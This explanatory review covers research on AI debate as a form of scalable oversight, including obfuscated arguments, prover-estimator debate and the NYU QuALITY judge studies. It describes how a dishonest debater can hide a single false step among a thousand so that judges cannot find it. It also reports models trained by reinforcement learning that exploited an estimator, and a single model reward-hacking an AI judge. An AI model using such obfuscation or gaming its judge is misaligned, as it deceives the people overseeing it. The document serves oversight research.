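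After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many false assumptions, which make it easy to defend almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false, and not knowing is an advantage because an opponent with the same knowledge won't know either.

Barnes and Christiano published arguments of this kind for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree in which every claim rests on the claims below it. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than to look at every claim. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

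### One false step in a thousand

The method is easiest to check in formal logic, where "P implies Q", written P ⇒ Q, is false only if P is true and Q is false. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. They pick a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, as far as either debater can tell, and claim two things:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If (1) and (2) were both true, F would be true. Because F is false, exactly one of them is false. The false one is (1) if A is false and (2) if A is true. The honest debater would have to know whether A is true to know which one to challenge.

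The dishonest debater then picks two more statements with a 50% chance of being true, B and C. They use B to defend (1) and C to defend (2):

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of these four steps is false, and which one it is depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| If A is | and | then the only false step is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | 1.1 |
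| false | B is false | 1.2 |
| true | C is true | 2.1 |
| true | C is false | 2.2 |

In the first row, B is true and A is false, so B ⇒ A is false and (1.1) is the mistake. Step (1.2) is true because it starts from a false statement. Steps (2.1) and (2.2) both end in A ⇒ F, which is true whenever A is false, so they are true too. If A, B and C are independent, each of the four steps has a 25% chance of being the false one.

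The odd form of (1.1) keeps the debater from adding unnecessary mistakes. If the debater had defended A by claiming B and B ⇒ A, B might have been false even when A was true. Under (1.1), a true claim always splits into two true claims and a false claim always splits into one true and one false, so an argument for a false claim still contains only one mistake however many times the debater splits it.

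After *d* rounds of splitting there are 2^*d* steps, one of which is false. With *d* = 10 there are 1,024 steps, so checking one at random finds the mistake about once in 1,000 tries. An honest debater who has to guess which half to challenge in each of the ten rounds has the same chance of finding it. Even a judge with time to check 100 different steps would miss it about nine times out of ten.

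The newer rules don't help much. Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but a debater making this kind of argument can answer every question consistently. An honest debater can accept a penalty to choose where the debate goes next, but doesn't know which choice will lead to the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano added a rule for claims that can't all be true. If the honest debater knows that one of two claims is false but doesn't know which, giving each a 50% chance leaves out the fact that they can't both be true. The rule lets the debater say that the first is 50% likely to be true, and that the second has no chance of being true if the first is. This describes the debater's beliefs correctly but doesn't help anyone work out which claim is false.

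### Why the judge can't tell

A judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest arguments about physics are also long. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest argument trees for comparison, and each had around 30 claims when less than half filled in. Among the claims at the bottom, which a judge would have to decide, the biggest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

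Many of the steps in these honest arguments also depended on each other, so an error in any one of them could ruin the whole argument. A dishonest debater can therefore answer a long honest argument by claiming to be sure it contains a mistake but not to know where, which is what an honest debater would say about an obfuscated argument. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two apart, because the step will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

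Even honest experts sometimes give a judge an argument that isn't the real reason for their belief. For example, a physicist may reach an answer using shortcuts they trust from experience, then have to build a completely different argument for a judge who lacks that experience.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge for others to factor. The debaters argue over whether it has any factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater says it does, citing a primality test that shows the number isn't prime and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, so there are none.

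The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but not which. Someone who always knew which part of the range contained a factor could keep dividing that part and find the factor after about 1,000 correct choices. Nobody knows how to do this for a number this large. The dishonest debater can meanwhile say that the proof of the primality test must contain a mistake, but that they don't know where it is.

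Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, that is a good reason to trust it, but failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that there isn't one. Judges could learn to reject arguments like the dishonest one. A reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. The physics examples are more worrying because the honest and dishonest arguments look much more alike. Barnes and Christiano also pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

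### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

The results that put debate in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real AI systems to have this, but the OpenAI team had hoped that clever ways of representing a problem would still let those systems find mistakes in enormous arguments.

Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could solve in a reasonable time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin is very powerful but can't be trusted, so he has to write out a proof. Arthur checks it in limited time and may choose at random which parts to read. The proof therefore has to be short enough to write down in full, which removes most of the advantage of debate. With enough computing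 power to check every step, we could skip the debate, have both sides write out their arguments, and check them with a model trained to imitate a human checker.

A judge could still trust an argument short enough that checking steps at random would find a mistake, or one robust enough that it could only be wrong if it contained many mistakes. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified in either way. A human expert can be right to have 90% confidence in an answer without being able to justify that confidence in steps a layperson can check. An AI system that has learned from huge amounts of data might often be in the same position.

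They also expected trouble for iterated amplification, a related proposal that trains a model to answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. The model might split a question into parts that it can't answer, and sometimes we could find this out only by going through every part.

### How good is the evidence?

The logic example proves that such arguments exist. For physics, the evidence is a handful of constructed arguments and the experience of the people who wrote them. Barnes and Christiano didn't report how often obfuscated arguments won or how often an honest debater found the mistake. They also found examples in free-text debates, but dishonest debaters had so many other tactics there that it was hard to tell how much obfuscated arguments helped.

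A reader asked whether the researchers had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and whether the problem was peculiar to physics. The researchers replied that they hadn't done so systematically. This is a big gap, because a debater's failure to find the mistake in their own argument doesn't show that a better physicist would also fail. On the other hand, people may not be naturally good at making such arguments, so experiments with human debaters could understate the danger from AI systems.

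The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the honest debater might not be able to explain their suspicion. A physicist may feel from experience that an approach will make a problem messy, but a judge who hasn't solved many physics problems can't check that feeling.

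Michael and colleagues later reported that obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in the NYU debates over stories hidden from the judge. Their debaters could check doubtful claims against the full story, so this is weak evidence about the physics debates.

### Writing out the whole argument first

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand, so that each could quote passages from the other's and demand support for them. According to the reply, this works and is close to how debates would probably run in practice. But the time it takes grows with the length of the argument, so it can only settle questions in the complexity class MA.

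*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a formal protocol with a similar trade-off. An honest debater can always win without unlimited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument. An AI system that had written a large piece of software, for example, would have to document how and why every part worked, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In ordinary recursive debate, the two sides could go straight to the one function they disagreed about.

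### Making the other side find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the speed of recursive debate without requiring the honest critic to find the flaw. One debater, Alice (the *prover*), answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims. The other, Bob (the *estimator*), only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a human can judge.

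The scoring depends on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, Alice splits it into smaller claims, and his probabilities for those imply that the original claim is 80% likely. Alice gains points if she said 30% was too low and loses points if she said it was too high. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces Bob's second estimate. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

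If Alice presents the four steps from the logic example, Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with his belief that F is false. Alice doesn't know whether A, B and C are true either, so she can't tell which of his probabilities is too high, and Bob wins without finding the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works more generally. For any strategy Alice might use, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can keep her average score down to roughly what she earns for correct answers. One part of Bob's computation grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims Alice presents in each round. This is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only when *q* is small.

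An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires two assumptions. The first is that she can correctly answer every claim that might come up. This is a strong assumption, since experts often can't turn what they know into steps a layperson could follow, as Barnes and Christiano point out.

The second assumption is *stability*, which means that small doubts about the individual claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4.

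An argument that needs every step to be true is much more fragile, because ρ then equals *q*, the number of claims in each round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates of *d* rounds to get a useful signal. For an honest argument with the same shape as the logic example, where ρ is 2 and *d* is 10, that is about 1,000 debates, so the protocol is no better than checking steps at random. With five rounds of ten claims each and ρ = 4, the protocol would need about 1,000 debates, while random checking would need about 100,000.

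If Alice can't find a stable way to argue for a correct answer, Bob can defeat her by doubting many claims a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol still rejects false arguments, and it can't tell true and false arguments apart when they are unstable. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The honest physics arguments from 2020 seem to fall between these two cases, because they weren't formal proofs but one mistake could ruin many of them.

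The first version of the main theorem also contained an error because of how it defined stability, and three new co-authors found and corrected it. The revised version, from July 2026, still gives a guarantee about average results rather than about each question. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because every step requires knowing the true answers.

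### Trying it with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, as prover and estimator on questions from QuALITY. Larger models judged the final claims in place of humans. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to the larger models' verdicts. The prover learned through reinforcement learning, with one update for every five of the estimator's. This ratio follows the theory's assumption that the estimator has time to adapt to whatever the prover is doing.

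The training didn't produce truthful debates. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure, and that training doesn't reliably find the honest strategies that should win according to the theory. But even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so it's hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the protocol. The test also used the uncorrected 2025 version of the theory.

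*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind, gives a more encouraging result. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, using another language model as the judge. When they trained a single model to earn high scores from the judge, its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. With debate, scores and accuracy rose together. But we can't tell from higher accuracy on problems like these whether a debater could still win with a mistake that neither side can find.

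## Written arguments on QuALITY for judges short of time

The physics debates led to many new rules but no published figures for judge accuracy. In 2022, a group at NYU ran two experiments that reported judge accuracy and had control conditions, but they used a much simpler kind of debate. Hired writers wrote arguments for each of two answers to a question about a story. Judges, who didn't have enough time to read the story and couldn't question the writers, then picked an answer. In both experiments, judges who read the arguments did no better than judges who saw only the excerpts the writers had chosen from the story.

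### Questions that hurried readers get wrong

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built the QuALITY dataset to test whether language models could understand a long text as a whole, so they needed questions that nobody could reliably answer by searching for a phrase. They hired 22 writers, most with a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a passage in full and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Writers earned an extra $1.20 for each question that most hurried readers got wrong, provided that most unhurried readers found it clear and agreed with the writer's answer.

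Workers on Mechanical Turk checked every question in a hurried check and an unhurried one. In the hurried check, five workers read the question and its four answers, then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords. The passage then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose an answer. In the unhurried check, three or five workers read the whole passage first. They also rated whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the passage a reader needed, and which wrong answer was the most tempting.

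Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions. The HARD subset is the 3,360 that most of the hurried workers got wrong. To estimate how well people can do, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions without a time limit. The majority answer was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on HARD questions. Michael and colleagues later used only HARD questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and that those readers thought needed more than a sentence or two of context.

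The HARD label reflects how difficult an answer is to find in 45 seconds, which depends partly on the reader. The hurried workers improved with practice, from 39.5% correct in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, so some early questions might not have been labeled HARD if the same workers had seen them later. HARD questions don't seem to require much more of the passage than other questions. Unhurried readers said they needed at least a third of the passage for 26.1% of HARD questions, compared with 21.7% of the rest.

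In a debate, somebody who knows the story may be able to settle a question by pointing to the right paragraph. *L-Eval* (2023), which reuses 202 QuALITY questions to test language models on long texts, reports that extracted paragraphs are enough to solve most of them. Pang and colleagues had concluded otherwise. They gave language models a few hundred words of each passage, chosen for their similarity to the correct answer, and the best model got 78.3% right, about 15 points below people. But these were 2021 models, and the sentences worded most like an answer aren't always the ones that prove it.

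### One argument for each answer

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues reduced each question's options to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. They used a wrong answer if at least three of the five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the unhurried readers had called it the most tempting. Not all of the study's questions belonged to the HARD subset that Pang and colleagues had defined, because a question could meet the second criterion without being in that subset.

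Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers, chosen from 112 applicants after a paid trial. Each writer read a passage and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, using one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters each as support. The researchers didn't tell writers which answers were correct, although someone who has read the story would usually know. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published dataset has 2,944 arguments about 112 passages, and half of the arguments are for correct answers.

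The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then started a 90-second timer, which revealed the whole passage and, depending on the condition, excerpts and arguments for both answers. Clicking on an excerpt took the judge to its place in the passage. When the timer ran out, everything disappeared and the judge had 30 seconds to choose an answer. Judges earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for each correct answer.

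Three judges answered each question in each condition, and no judge saw the same question twice. About a tenth of the questions were attention checks. In the conditions with excerpts, for example, these checks paired the wrong answer with material from a different question. The median judge passed 88.9% of the checks, so most were making an effort.

Parrish and colleagues break down accuracy by which group of readers had chosen the wrong answer as tempting. About half of the questions are in the table's first row.

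| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage only | Passage and excerpts | Passage, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though judges still did slightly better than with the passage alone. Comparing only the full debate with no debate would have shown a small benefit, which might have been attributed to the arguments.

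The paper reports no statistical test of the difference between the conditions, but the experiment was fairly large. The published questions alone imply about 4,400 judgments per condition. If we treat these as independent, which isn't quite right because each judge answered many questions, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about two points. A five-point gain from the arguments would very likely have shown up in the results. The study is good evidence that these arguments, presented in this way, added nothing useful to the excerpts.

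### Why the excerpts helped and the arguments didn't

Too little time seems an unlikely explanation. During a pilot with a separate group of judges, some complained that they couldn't finish reading the arguments in 60 seconds, so Parrish and colleagues raised the limit to 90 and then 120. Accuracy barely changed, and the extra time helped most when judges had only the passage. In the main experiment, most judges answered before their 90 seconds were up.

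Response times suggest that many judges didn't read the arguments closely. The median judge took 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 with excerpts and 57 with excerpts and arguments. Two full-length arguments come to about 170 words, which would take around 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Since the arguments added only three seconds to the median, judges must have skimmed them, ignored them or spent less time on the passage.

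In a follow-up survey, 51 of 91 judges said they had used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them too misleading, and the other 19 gave answers that didn't fit either group. Judges who reported reading the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because judges who read the excerpts may also be more careful in other ways.

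An excerpt also saves the judge from searching, and one click shows the text around it. An argument is not a similar shortcut, because it gives a writer's interpretation of the scene, and the judge knows that one of the two writers is defending a wrong answer.

The writers in this study also couldn't respond to each other. In one published example, the question is what showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The correct answer is that he didn't realise people at a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is that he behaved quaintly at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes real lines showing that Si cared little for luxury and would have preferred something more tangible than a watch. The writer defending the correct answer quotes the bar scene and never mentions the banquet. A judge who reads both gets two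 reasonable cases for Si's modesty, but no explanation of why one answers the question better.

Some judges seem to have relied on superficial features. An answer gained about 1.2 percentage points in popularity for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for correct answers weren't significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones. Each additional excerpt added 4.2 points when judges also saw arguments and 2.8 when they saw only excerpts. Even the excerpts could therefore mislead judges, because a writer could gain votes by quoting more often.

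### A round of counter-arguments

Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because they were independent of each other, so for the two-turn study the team hired new writers (ten according to the main text, twelve according to the appendix) to answer the existing arguments. Each writer saw both arguments and replied to one of them, adding further excerpts if they wanted. Writers replying to a correct argument earned 75 cents for every judge who chose the wrong answer or abstained, so they could earn the full bonus just by making judges unsure. Writers replying to a wrong argument earned 20 cents for every judge who chose the correct answer.

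The researchers hired judges through Upwork, a freelancing website, instead of Mechanical Turk. They chose 32 of 144 applicants for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best once they could see the passage. These judges answered each question twice, before and after seeing either excerpts with arguments or excerpts alone. The researchers left out a passage-only condition because the single-turn study had already shown that excerpts help.

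Parrish and colleagues based the limit of five minutes for each judgment on the pilot. In three-quarters of cases there, the selected judges took up to 101 seconds over the first arguments and up to 195 seconds once they could open the passage, a total of almost five minutes. At 250 words a minute, a judge could read a quarter of a 5,000-word story in five minutes, and then had another five for the second judgment. That much time makes it hard to blame the result on rushed judges, but it also meant they had less need of a debater to tell them what was in the story.

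The paper's worked example, picked at random, shows how little an argument might add. The question is about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off a group of humans. In both answers, the ship wants to deliver the humans unharmed, but the recipients are its masters in the correct answer and bounty hunters in the wrong one.

The writer defending the correct answer quotes the ship pleading with a passenger called Kane not to hurt himself, because its masters would be displeased. The ship later agrees to return to the Moon when Kane threatens to kill everyone on board. The writer adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The other writer quotes the same plea and argues that the masters are probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

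In the second round, the writer replying to the correct argument calls it deceptive and quotes a line comparing the humans to rabbits in a snare, to show that the masters had set a trap. The masters may well have set one, but that doesn't make them bounty hunters. The writer replying to the wrong argument quotes the ship telling the passengers that its masters only want to question and examine them. This is probably the best evidence in the debate, because it gives the masters a different motive.

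But a judge in the excerpts-only condition would see that line too. The judge could also notice that no excerpt mentions bounty hunters, or search the story for the word. The correct argument includes this useful point, but the wrong argument encourages the judge to treat a guess about the masters as if it were in the text.

To check whether poor writing explained the result, the researchers rated all the arguments for four randomly chosen passages from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the best possible argument for that side. First-round arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. Between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer. The ratings are rough, since two people rating the same argument typically differed by 1 to 2 points, but the writers don't seem to have done a bad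 job.

The raters also noticed that the questions differed in kind. On some, one answer was plainly false, and its defender had to lie or quote out of context. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be partly right, with the correct one only better or more complete. Such questions should be hard to settle by debate, because a reader's sense of a story's mood comes from many small details, and a few quotations may not convey it. Pang and colleagues sorted a sample of 500 QuALITY questions by hand and found that 27.8% required the reader to interpret something or understand a symbol.

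### Paying judges to abstain

In many real decisions a wrong answer does more damage than no answer, so a debate might still be useful if it leaves the judge unsure rather than confidently wrong. Parrish and colleagues gave judges a seven-point slider that ran from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, with abstention in the middle, and paid them according to where they put it. The payments for a slight lean towards the correct answer follow from the average earnings the paper calculates for different strategies.

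| Position of the slider | Simple scheme | Stricter scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confident and correct | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Moderately confident and correct | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Slightly confident and correct | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
| Abstained | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
| Slightly confident and wrong | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Moderately confident and wrong | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Fully confident and wrong | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

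Under the simple scheme, a judge who is 60% sure would earn an average of 16 cents by leaning slightly towards the likelier answer and 15 cents by abstaining. Under the stricter scheme, the same judge would earn about 14 cents by leaning slightly and 20 cents by abstaining. Parrish and colleagues describe the schemes as rewarding abstention below 60% and 75% confidence, but the break-even points are about 57% and 71%.

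The researchers introduced the stricter scheme partway through because judges were more confident than expected. In a survey after the pilot, several had said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to look indecisive or thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. When the payments changed, the researchers also told the judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong and that nobody would lose the job for doing it often. Because the payments and instructions changed together, after the judges had had some practice, we can't say how much of the later change came from the money.

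| Scheme and judgment | What the judge saw besides the passage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Simple, first | Excerpts and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Simple, second | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple, second | Excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Stricter, first | Excerpts | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
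| Stricter, first | Excerpts and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| Stricter, second | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Stricter, second | Excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the simple scheme, arguments made judges slightly less accurate. Leaving out abstentions, they were right about 78% of the time with arguments and 81% without. Under the stricter scheme, they were right 82% of the time on the first judgment and 83% on the second, with or without arguments. Arguments did make them abstain a little more often, so they gave fewer correct answers but almost as many wrong ones.

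The counter-arguments don't seem to have helped either. Under the stricter scheme, accuracy rose by 4.1 points on the second judgment for judges with arguments and by 3.4 points for judges with only excerpts. Most of the improvement probably came from the additional time and excerpts, which both groups had.

Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions to determine whether the average change is large relative to how much the change varies between judges. The three factors were whether judges saw arguments, whether the judgment was their first or second, and which payment scheme applied. With abstentions excluded, no factor or combination of factors had a significant effect on accuracy.

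They then repeated the analysis using the full slider. Only the payment scheme had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). In this kind of comparison, the 12 is one less than the number of judges, so the analysis seems to have included 13 of the 16.

The paper concludes that debate is potentially harmful to accuracy on this kind of task when judges have little reason to abstain. The evidence for harm is weak, because the three-point loss under the simple scheme wasn't significant, and an experiment with 13 judges could easily miss a small effect in either direction.

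### What the null results can show

Judges in both studies had plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling on accuracy can't explain either study's results. In the best condition of the single-turn study, judges choosing between two answers were right about 74% of the time, while unhurried readers choosing among four were right on 89.1% of HARD questions.

The judges didn't depend on the debaters, though. With only the passage and 90 seconds to search it, they scored between 62% and 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. An argument could help only by telling them something they hadn't learned from the excerpts or their own search. The two-turn study made this harder by keeping the judges who had done best with the passage in front of them, and who may have needed arguments least. A judge who can't open the source has to rely entirely on the debaters, and might use the same arguments quite differently.

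Fixed texts also can't do much of what debate is supposed to do. A judge who misunderstood the question, as one did in Irving and Askell's informal debates, couldn't tell the writers. Even in the two-turn study, nobody replied to the counter-arguments, and a judge wavering between two readings of a scene couldn't ask either writer about it. Parrish and colleagues called the single-turn study limited in scope and not strong evidence against the broader usefulness of debate. Their two-turn paper leaves open that debate might help with highly technical questions.

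The excerpts-only condition was also, in effect, a debate, conducted entirely in quotations. Two people assigned opposing answers had each searched the story for the best evidence for their own, and seeing what both had found raised the judge's accuracy. But neither study tested excerpts chosen by one person, whether a neutral reader or an advocate for a single answer, so we can't tell whether the opposition mattered or whether any informed reader's excerpts would have worked as well.

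The studies also didn't test a single adviser arguing for one answer, right or wrong, so they don't show whether hearing two opposing experts is safer than relying on one who may be lying. Michael and colleagues made that comparison in 2023 with judges who couldn't see the passage but could ask questions. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting one expert.

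## How the 2023 New York University debates were run

In the 2022 studies, a judge who trusted neither writer could still search the story. Michael and colleagues gave their judges no access to the story. The judges could learn about it only from people who had read it, but could question them for as long as they liked.

### The story and the two answers

Michael and colleagues took their questions from the HARD subset of QuALITY and used only stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Three unhurried readers had checked 59% of the questions, and five had checked the rest. The researchers used only questions that all of these readers had answered correctly. They left out questions that the readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context, because one quotation might settle the debate.

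Each question had three wrong answers. The researchers used the one that unhurried readers had most often picked as the best "distractor".

The readers' opinions on context and distractors were a rough guide. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.71 for the answers, but only 0.21 for the best distractor and 0.12 for the amount of context. So some of the wrong answers were probably not the hardest to argue against, and some questions could still be settled with one quotation.

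QuALITY also cuts texts off at about 6,000 words, so around 40% of its Gutenberg stories have no ending. In one debate about the meaning of a story's title, the dishonest debater blamed a lack of evidence on the missing ending.

Judges had to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, even if the writer might have made a mistake. One question asked for the specialties of two doctors, and the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". A debater pointed out that both were wrong, since the story gives the specialties as medicine and surgery, and then argued about what the writer must have been thinking.

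### A debate about an asteroid

At the start of a debate, the judge read the question and the two answers, gave each answer a probability, and could add any first thoughts. Debaters A and B each defended a randomly assigned answer. In a debate about the story *Cosmic Yo-Yo*, the question was what gave a woman called Starre the right to claim an asteroid. Debater A had to argue that, by common law, asteroids up to a certain size belong to whoever is on them. Debater B had to argue that Starre's grandfather had bought it for her. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% probability.

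Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. A speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The website highlights these quotes in yellow and numbers them by their position in the story. A panel next to the transcript shows all the quotes so far in story order, so the judge can see how they fit together and where the gaps are. Debaters can also type out a passage as ordinary text, but the judge can't check that it's accurate.

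Debater A quoted Starre explaining the law in almost the same words as the answer. Debater B said that the grandfather had bought the asteroid and that its size was irrelevant, but B's quotes contained little except names.

The judge goes next, and has up to 750 characters to ask questions, request evidence or give their view of the debate so far. The judge also updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see, and either ends the debate or takes a small penalty for another round. Here the judge moved to 85% for A and asked B to respond to A's quote.

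After the opening statements, A writes first in each round and B can reply to what A has just written. The judge sees neither speech until both are finished, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write.

In the second round, B claimed that Starre was lying to avoid an arranged marriage. The judge moved to 91% for A and asked for evidence of the lie and of the purchase. B replied with a line about rich men holding weddings on asteroids, which didn't show that anybody had bought this one. The judge ended the debate at 99% for A, the correct answer.

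Debater B has the last word in every round after the first. A judge in another debate wondered whether B seemed more convincing only for this reason. Because the debaters' answers were assigned at random, speaking last shouldn't favour the honest side on average, but it could still affect individual debates.

In each round, the two debaters together can reveal at most 500 characters, or about 1.8% of an average story. The judge therefore sees very little of the story directly unless the debate is long.

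When a debate ended, everyone saw the correct answer and filled in a feedback form. Judges explained why they were right or wrong and rated each debater's evidence. Debaters rated how well each side used the evidence available in the story, and said whether they thought the "correct" answer was right. Participants found out who else took part only after submitting the form. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback immediately because they wanted judges to learn from their mistakes and get as good as possible during data collection. Someone using debate to answer a question with no known answer couldn't give judges this feedback.

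### Scoring the judge and the debaters

The judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0, for a judge who is immediately certain and right.

| Final probability on the correct answer | Times continued | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.00 |
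| 90% | 0 | −0.15 |
| 90% | 2 | −0.25 |
| 99% | 2 | −0.11 |
| 10% | 2 | −3.42 |

The fourth row is the score in the *Cosmic Yo-Yo* debate. Stopping after the first round, at 85%, would have scored −0.23, so the two extra rounds raised the score despite the penalty for using them.

Like the scoring rule that Barnes and Christiano had adopted for debaters in 2020, this one rewards people for stating their real beliefs. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an answer. Reporting 90% instead would gain 0.36 points if the answer is correct but lose 1.58 points if it's wrong. The judge would average −1.10 by reporting 90%, −1.00 by reporting 50%, and −0.88 by reporting 70%. In general, a judge who believes an answer with probability *q* and reports *p* has an average score, before the penalty, of

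*q* log₂(*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* equals *q*. The penalty doesn't change that, because it's the same whichever answer turns out to be correct.

Only the final probability counts towards the score. Michael and colleagues argue that judges have no reason to misstate their beliefs in earlier rounds either, but this doesn't seem quite right. The debaters can see the earlier probabilities, so a judge who is nearly convinced might pretend to be undecided to get better evidence from them.

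The penalty discourages judges from letting a debate run until the debaters have quoted most of the story. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 by working out when another round would be worthwhile. For a judge who is 90% confident in an answer, and whose probabilities are accurate, another round is worthwhile if it would raise that to 92%. A judge at 50% needs a bigger change, to about 63% for one answer or the other. Judges often stopped earlier than they should have. Michael and colleagues suggest this was because they hadn't accounted for the time and effort of judging another round.

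A debater's score is log₂ of the final probability the judge gives to that debater's answer. In the *Cosmic Yo-Yo* debate, A scored −0.01 and B scored −6.64. Debaters receive no length penalty, because a penalty would let a debater who expected to lose improve their score by losing faster, perhaps by arguing badly on purpose.

When one debater gains points, the other loses points, but not necessarily the same number. A debater who raises the judge's confidence in their answer from 1% to 10% gains 3.3 points, while one who raises it from 50% to 99% gains only one. A debater who is losing badly therefore has a strong incentive to create a little doubt, even with no real hope of winning.

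These scores didn't affect anyone's pay, and judges earned an hourly wage. The researchers ranked participants by average score on three leaderboards, one each for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, so how hard people tried depended on how much they cared about their ranking.

### Consultancy

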